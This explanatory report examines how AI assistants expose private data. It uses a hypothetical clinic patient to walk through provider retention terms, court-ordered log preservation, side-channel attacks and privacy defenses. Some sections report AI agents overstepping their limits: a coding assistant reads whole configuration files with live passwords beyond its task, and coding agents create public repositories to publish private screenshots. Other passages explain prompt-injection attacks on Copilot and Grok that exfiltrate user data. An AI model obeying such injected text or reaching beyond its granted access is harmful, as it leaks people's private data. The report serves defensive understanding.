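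An integrity check can also fail if the software misidentifies the source of an instruction. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot attack, which starts when an employee clicks a link. The link's address carries the attacker's text into Copilot's prompt, where software might treat it as the employee's own request. The attack could expose emails, meeting details, private files and login codes. Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

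### A web page that took Grok users' chats

People often tell a chatbot about their health, so a chat history can be as sensitive as a medical record. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that begins when a user asks for a summary of a web page. The page contains instructions disguised so that filters can't read them, and Grok recovers them by running code. Grok then sends the user's chat data to the attacker through a tool with internet access. The user doesn't have to click anything and sees no warning.

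Adversa AI demonstrated this on the live product and withheld the working attack text. It had told xAI about the attack in June 2026, and it still worked on August 19, the day before the report came out.

The researchers think the attack works because the model trusts instructions more when they appear as the output of its own code. Information-flow control is designed to prevent this confusion by keeping the untrusted label on text recovered from a stranger's page. Adversa AI similarly recommends that software record the origin of data and hold back tool calls that depend on fetched or decrypted text.

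The chats belonged to the person using Grok, so a check on the user's identity would have allowed the assistant to read them. Summarizing a web page doesn't require old conversations, so a limit based on the task would have withheld them from the assistant, and they could not have leaked to the page.

### A coding assistant that read live passwords

Coding assistants often work on a developer's own computer, where they can open most of the files that the developer can. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on an assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the settings on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and HR tokens. (A token is a string of characters that works like a password.)

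No attacker was involved in this case. The assistant read more than its task required, as the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes did. It also repeated the mistake across sessions, so correcting it in one session may do little to prevent the mistake in the next unless someone changes the agent's permissions or standing instructions.

Part of the evidence is the assistant's own admission. A model can misreport what it did, so a log of the assistant's tool calls would be stronger evidence. But the risk doesn't depend on the admission. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company receives any password the assistant reads, so the owner has to replace the password even if nobody has misused it. An HR token also puts other people at risk, because it may give access to employees' personal records.

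Access control would have been the most direct remedy. A code review doesn't require production passwords, so the assistant should have run under an account that couldn't read them. When a task does need a password, ordinary software can log in for the assistant and return only the result. Information-flow control could also help by keeping the password in a hidden variable, as FIDES does. But the system would first have to recognize the password as secret, which is difficult if the assistant can open any file through a general-purpose command line.

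### Screenshots that agents published for reviewers

Developers who change the look of a web page often ask a coding agent to attach "before" and "after" screenshots for colleagues to review. Glow's *PixelLeak* (September 2026) reports finding more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organizations, including a leading AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

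Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, attributes the leak to a limit in GitHub's command-line tool, which could add text to a proposed code change but couldn't attach a picture. People could drag the picture into a browser window instead, but this wasn't possible for agents working from the command line. The agents therefore created public repositories (project folders on GitHub), put the screenshots there, and linked to them from the private review page.

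Glow reproduced this in a laboratory with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The instructions required that the images be visible to reviewers but allowed only one file, a web page, in the private repository. The agent satisfied both requirements and reported, "so I created a new public repo." The run shows how an agent can end up publishing private images, but it doesn't by itself prove that agents, rather than hurried developers, created every repository Glow found.

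Unlike the demonstrations on Copilot and Grok, PixelLeak exposed real data to anyone on the internet. The screenshots included customers' billing records, an internal payments console and unreleased features. It is hard to say how many outsiders looked at them. The leak was also hard for companies to notice. Heaton writes that 93 percent of the cases were under employees' personal usernames, which a search of the company's own GitHub account would miss, and that scanners for leaked passwords read text but not pictures.

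GitHub's tool can now attach images, according to Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article. That would remove the original reason for the workaround. But some teams had saved the workaround in skill files, reusable instructions their agents share. Those agents may keep publishing screenshots until someone edits the files.

A rule against creating public repositories would have stopped the agent, but a rule on who may read the screenshots would not have, because the agent was working for a developer who could see them. The confidentiality rule in information-flow control would also have blocked the upload, since only the company's staff may read the screenshot and everyone may read a public page. This check can work without recognizing a billing record in a picture, but the screenshot must inherit a label from the program on display, and the check must interpret whatever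 command the agent uses to upload the file. As in the other cases, no amount of noise added during training would have kept the images private.

### What the reports leave uncounted

Microsoft's fixes are good evidence that the Copilot flaws existed. The PixelLeak figures all come from Glow, and the main evidence for the Grok report is Adversa AI's own demonstration.

Most of those who report these flaws also sell security products. Ravia recommends Aim's software as protection against attacks like EchoLeak, and Adversa AI sells a security platform for agents. This gives them a reason to look for serious flaws and to make them sound as alarming as possible. Readers can give more weight to what the agent's vendor has confirmed or another team has reproduced than to a claim that an attack is the first of its kind.

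A demonstration also can't show how often criminals used the same attack. Cato can say only that it knows of no victims, whereas Microsoft can search its own server records. Victims may not notice, since an employee whose Copilot followed the EchoLeak email could have received an ordinary-looking answer that didn't mention the email. Companies that discover a leak privately may never report it, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody used the attack.

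The number of published flaws is a poor guide to which product is safest. Copilot may appear often because many companies use it, which attracts both researchers and attackers. Comparing products would require knowing how hard people had looked for flaws in each one.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarizes figures from GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys. In 2025, code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of human developers' changes. The comparison is better evidence of how often leaks happen than any single case, but it doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference, because people who use AI assistants may also work on different projects or have less experience. It also covers only leaks in public code, so it would miss the Copilot and Grok attacks.

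### Training data exposed by a product

Products have also revealed personal information from their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that an unusual prompt could make ChatGPT print memorized passages, some of which contained real people's contact details. They matched the passages to text in a large collection of web pages, which confirmed that ChatGPT had memorized them.

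The Copilot attacks could reach private mail and files, whereas the confirmed passages from ChatGPT were already on the web. This difference partly reflects what researchers can prove. They can plant a made-up secret in a Copilot test mailbox, but not in the training data of a model that has already been trained. To confirm that such a model memorized a passage, they need a copy of the text, and most of the copies they can get are public.

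The fixes also differ. Microsoft could block one way for data to leak out of Copilot by changing its servers, but when a chatbot company blocks a prompt that extracts memorized text, the text remains in the model's weights.

For these reasons, a short list of confirmed training-data leaks wouldn't show that such leaks are rare. Suppose the clinic's fine-tuned model repeated a line from Ruth Hale's old visit note to another patient. That patient would have no copy of the note to check against and might assume the model had made the line up. The clinic could confirm the leak only if someone reported the answer or noticed it in a log.

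## What service providers store and what their traffic reveals

A log that helps the clinic confirm a leak also contains another copy of Ruth Hale's data. Other companies hold copies too, and a break-in, a court case or a misconfigured setting can expose those copies even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

### What one phone call leaves behind

Suppose the assistant uses OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models. When Ruth phones to book her follow-up, the assistant sends the model her request and part of her chart. The first five rows of the table follow OpenAI's published standard terms for developers.

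| What remains | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, including chart text and tool results, in logs for detecting misuse | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons |
| Saved responses | OpenAI, for the clinic's later use | At least 30 days by default |
| Agent conversations and document stores | OpenAI, for the clinic's later use | Until the clinic deletes them |
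| Cached calculations from earlier prompts | OpenAI's machines | Up to 24 hours |
| Arguments of calls to outside tools | The company that runs the tool | That company decides |
| Step-by-step traces and error reports | The clinic and any company that analyzes its logs | The clinic decides |

Error reports can also store private data, and they are easy to overlook. If the calendar rejects a booking, the software may save the whole failed request, including the title "epilepsy review", so that a programmer can find the fault. In AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues restrict what may appear in logs and files, even when the agent needs the same information elsewhere. The clinic could likewise log a patient number, the tool and the recipient, but not the text.

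OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. The agreement doesn't cover every feature, so if the clinic uses OpenAI's agent service, saved conversations or document stores, OpenAI may still store the charts that pass through them.

### Current retention and training terms

Providers often promise to delete data within 30 days, but they don't always start counting at the same point. OpenAI counts from when the user deletes an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, while Anthropic counts from when it receives text sent through its API. The table draws on OpenAI's developer terms and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

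| Service | Ordinary retention | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's settings |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI API | Misuse logs for up to 30 days; other storage depends on the feature | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's settings |
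| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Only with the customer's permission |

Some exceptions let Anthropic keep data for years. If its software flags a conversation as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. It keeps data linked to feedback, such as a thumbs-down, for five years. If a personal user allows training, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy of the conversation for up to five years.

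Deleting one copy of a user's data may leave others. A file saved separately in ChatGPT remains after the user deletes the chat. According to OpenAI, disconnecting a pharmacy account from ChatGPT stops future access, but pharmacy data already used in a chat stays until the user deletes that chat.

Service providers often change how long they keep user data. In 2025, Mireshghallah and Li reported that Anthropic kept feedback for up to ten years; the limit is now five. They also reported that Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default and human-reviewed conversations for three years, even if the user deleted them.

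### When saved chats become training data

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users who allow training on their chats can later opt out. Anthropic then leaves their chats out of future training, but does not remove them from training runs already in progress or from finished models.

The chats then pose a model-level risk, which is greater if someone discusses the same illness in 50 of them. As with visit notes, a differential privacy guarantee would have to cover all of a user's chats together.

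Developers can also redact chats before training. In April 2026, OpenAI released a downloadable model that finds and removes details such as names and bank account numbers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). Such a tool could remove Ruth's name but still leave a recognizable story about a small-town teacher who had a seizure and gave up driving.

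### Public links and open databases

Some chats have become public through a sharing feature. When a Grok user shared a conversation, the service created a link that anyone could open and search engines could find. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 370,000 conversations exposed through such links. Many of the users who shared them may have meant to show the chat to only one person. A provider can make the links expire and tell search engines to ignore shared pages, but neither step removes copies people have already saved.

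The open DeepSeek database, by contrast, exposed logs that users had never chosen to share. Stolen passwords can also expose chats. Mireshghallah and Li report that over 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details appeared on criminal markets. A thief who logs in to an account can read its whole saved history, so deleting old chats reduces what a thief can see.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would normally have deleted, because they might contain evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI had not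 stored.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. In October, the company said it was still holding some data from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. If in June Ruth had deleted a chat about her seizures, OpenAI could have kept a copy long past the usual 30 days, even though she had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

A separate dispute concerned which chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The court settled on 20 million, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news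 outlets* (2026), and OpenAI complied. In March 2026, the court ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The sample of 20 million chats ended before the first order began and, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes, left out deleted and temporary chats. It therefore did not include the deleted chats that the order had saved, and a user who had deleted a chat in time was better protected than one who had kept it.

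OpenAI ran the chats through software meant to remove or mask personal details, and restricted copying. Anderson Kill says it is unclear how well the masking worked. The concern is reasonable, since the agent that Ko and colleagues tested could identify some people from search histories that didn't include names. OpenAI points out that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in another case.

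### What timing and encrypted traffic reveal

An outsider can sometimes learn about a prompt without access to any log. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, so providers save the results of processing it. This practice, called prompt caching, lets the reply to the next prompt with the same beginning start sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how someone's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

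In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran statistical tests on commercial services and found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers told them about the sharing.

To learn Ruth's diagnosis this way, an attacker would have to guess everything that comes before it in the prompt. That is usually impossible, but a former employee might know that the clinic's prompts all start with fixed instructions, a patient's name and a diagnosis. They could then try a short list of illnesses. Giving each customer a separate cache stops strangers from making these guesses. Zero data retention doesn't prevent the attack, because OpenAI lists prompt caching as an exception.

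Encrypted traffic can also reveal the subject of a conversation. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the connection can still see the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on these patterns to recognize questions about money laundering among unrelated conversations.

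For many of the 28 models tested, the traffic classifiers separated conversations about a target topic from unrelated ones almost perfectly. When there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the target topic, the attack still found 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations on many models without a false alarm. An internet provider could use the attack to pick out a few people for closer attention. It would need a classifier trained for each topic and model, and it would learn the subject of a conversation but not the words.

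McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses: adding random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none fully stopped it. Some providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, then added random padding to their streamed answers. The clinic could avoid most of the problem by waiting for the complete answer before sending it, but this would add a delay, and the answer's total length would still be visible.

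### Hiding prompts from the model host

Short retention limits what a thief or a court can get later, but the host still receives Ruth's chart with every request that includes it. To prevent this, the clinic has to change what it sends or where the model runs. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on prompt privacy and 11 publicly available tools. The table shows the count for each classification.

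| Approach | Papers | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 12 | 0 |
| Removing or disguising private details | 8 | 4 |
| Cryptography or secure hardware | 5 | 2 |
| Contextual integrity | 2 | 0 |
| Running the model locally | 0 | 5 |
| No defense proposed | 4 | Not applicable |

The 12 papers under differential privacy include one that mainly presents an attack, in which Morris and colleagues recovered text from embeddings. The contrast with the tools is still large without it. But the papers came from four existing surveys and the tools from web searches, so the counts don't measure how many people use each approach.

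Ganesh and colleagues think the tools avoid differential privacy because developers favor methods that users find easy to understand and adopt. Another reason is probably that noise damages the prompt. A patient can't get useful advice about a drug if software has changed the drug's name. The noise may not hide much either, because if the software replaces Ruth's medicine with a similar one, the host can still infer that she has epilepsy.

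#### Noise in each character

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, tried to get around this by relying on the model to repair common words. Their software randomly replaces characters before the prompt leaves the user's computer. It chooses from 94 printable characters, and each original character survives with probability

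e^ε / (e^ε + 93)

At ε = 5.5, that is about 72 percent. The model then corrects the text as if it were full of typing errors. It can recognize a damaged "correspondence", but it has little information for correcting a wrong digit in a phone number. The test used 1,304 medical records and treated names, places, contact details and record numbers as sensitive. The table shows the share of words that GPT-4o mini restored exactly.

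| ε per character | Sensitive words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 74.1% | 92.5% |

At 5.5, summaries of the restored records were about 80 percent similar in meaning to summaries of the originals. Asking the model for a second attempt raised the share of sensitive words it restored to only 19.3 percent.

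The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Privacy losses add up across characters, so an eight-letter word has a total ε of 44. In practice, the protection comes from rare words being hard to guess. That helps hide Ruth's surname, but the method is designed to let the model restore common medical words such as "epilepsy".

Repeated prompts weaken the protection further. Suppose the clinic sends a random six-character code in five prompts, with fresh noise each time, and the host knows that all five are versions of the same code. The host could recover the whole code nearly 90 percent of the time by choosing the most frequent character in each position. The clinic could prevent this by saving the first noisy version and reusing it, as RootGuard does with numbers. The answer could still contain mistakes, since the noise can change a drug dose as easily as a phone number.

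#### Redaction and local models

A simpler tool redacts the prompt, replacing Ruth's name with a placeholder before sending it and putting the name back in the answer. This keeps the medical details accurate and is enough for many tasks, but Ganesh and colleagues warn that attackers can often infer the redacted details from the rest of the text. They consider redaction suitable for someone who wants help with casual emails but not for a company handling confidential documents.

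If the clinic runs the model on its own computers, no outside host receives the chart. The clinic then has to protect those computers and their logs itself, and it may have to use a less capable model. It could use the local model for charts and a cloud model for general questions, or divide the work as CaMeL's design allows.

#### Encryption, secure hardware and private retrieval

With homomorphic encryption, the host calculates on encrypted text and returns an encrypted answer that only the clinic can read. Additions and multiplications work fairly well this way, but language models also use other operations that are very slow under encryption. Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several companies so that none has the whole prompt. The companies must not collude, and their servers must exchange a lot of data. Ganesh and colleagues judge both methods far too resource-intensive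 for large models at present.

Secure hardware is more practical. The model runs in a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and blocks the host's other software from reading it. Before sending anything, the clinic's software can check a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. Tinfoil and Phala, the tools in the third row of the table, work this way. The clinic still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program inside, and an observer may still see when messages are sent and how long they are.

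Private information retrieval protects a different secret, which is the record someone looks up. In its simplest form, two companies hold identical copies of a database and don't share what they receive:

1. The clinic sends the first company a random list of record numbers.
2. It sends the second company the same list with one change: it adds the number it wants if that number was missing, or removes it if it was there.
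3. Each company combines all the records on its list into one block of data, using an operation in which two copies of the same record cancel out.
4. The clinic combines the two blocks in the same way. Everything cancels except the record it wanted.

Each list looks random on its own, so neither company learns which record the clinic wanted. But each has to process about half of the database for every request. The method would suit a search of medical literature, where the articles are public and only the clinic's interest in epilepsy is private. The model host can still see the article once the assistant adds it to a prompt.

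### Usage statistics without individual chats

Providers also study logs to learn what people use their models for. Differential privacy works much better for usage totals than for prompts. Suppose a provider publishes weekly counts for a fixed list of topics and counts each user under at most three topics. One user can then change the counts by at most three in total, so adding random noise with an average size of 3/ε to every count protects everything that user wrote during the week.

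With ε = 1, the typical error is about three people, which hardly matters for a topic with 20,000 users. If the provider publishes new counts every week for a year, the total ε for a regular user can reach 52, so the provider may need to add more noise or publish fewer reports. The noise protects only the published counts, not the logs.

### Keeping logs to catch misuse

Deleting logs quickly protects Ruth from thieves and lawsuits, but it can hide an attack on the clinic. If someone stole the assistant's password and copied a few charts each night, each request might look normal, and only someone who could compare several weeks of requests would see the pattern.

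Anthropic used this argument when it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, even for business customers with zero-retention agreements. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log they can't alter.

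Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. Their concern was reasonable, because strict controls on Anthropic's employees don't remove the stored copy or prevent a court from ordering its disclosure.

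In August, OpenAI previewed a compromise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated software compares related requests, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys only the customer holds. If the software detects a problem, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the risk, but its staff don't see the text. Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

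Anthropic announced a similar system in September. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review any warnings. Despite Willing's headline, the 30-day rule is still the default in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models from November 2026. Eligible customers have a temporary exemption until the new system is ready.

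Both designs reduce the number of people who can read Ruth's chart, but a program still has to process readable text to look for misuse. The clinic therefore has to trust the program to report only what the provider promises. It also becomes responsible for protecting the stored logs from its own staff and from intruders. Warning the customer works well if a thief is using the clinic's account, since the clinic wants to catch the thief, but less well if the customer is misusing the model. The provider therefore has reason to keep some ability to detect and block misuse itself.
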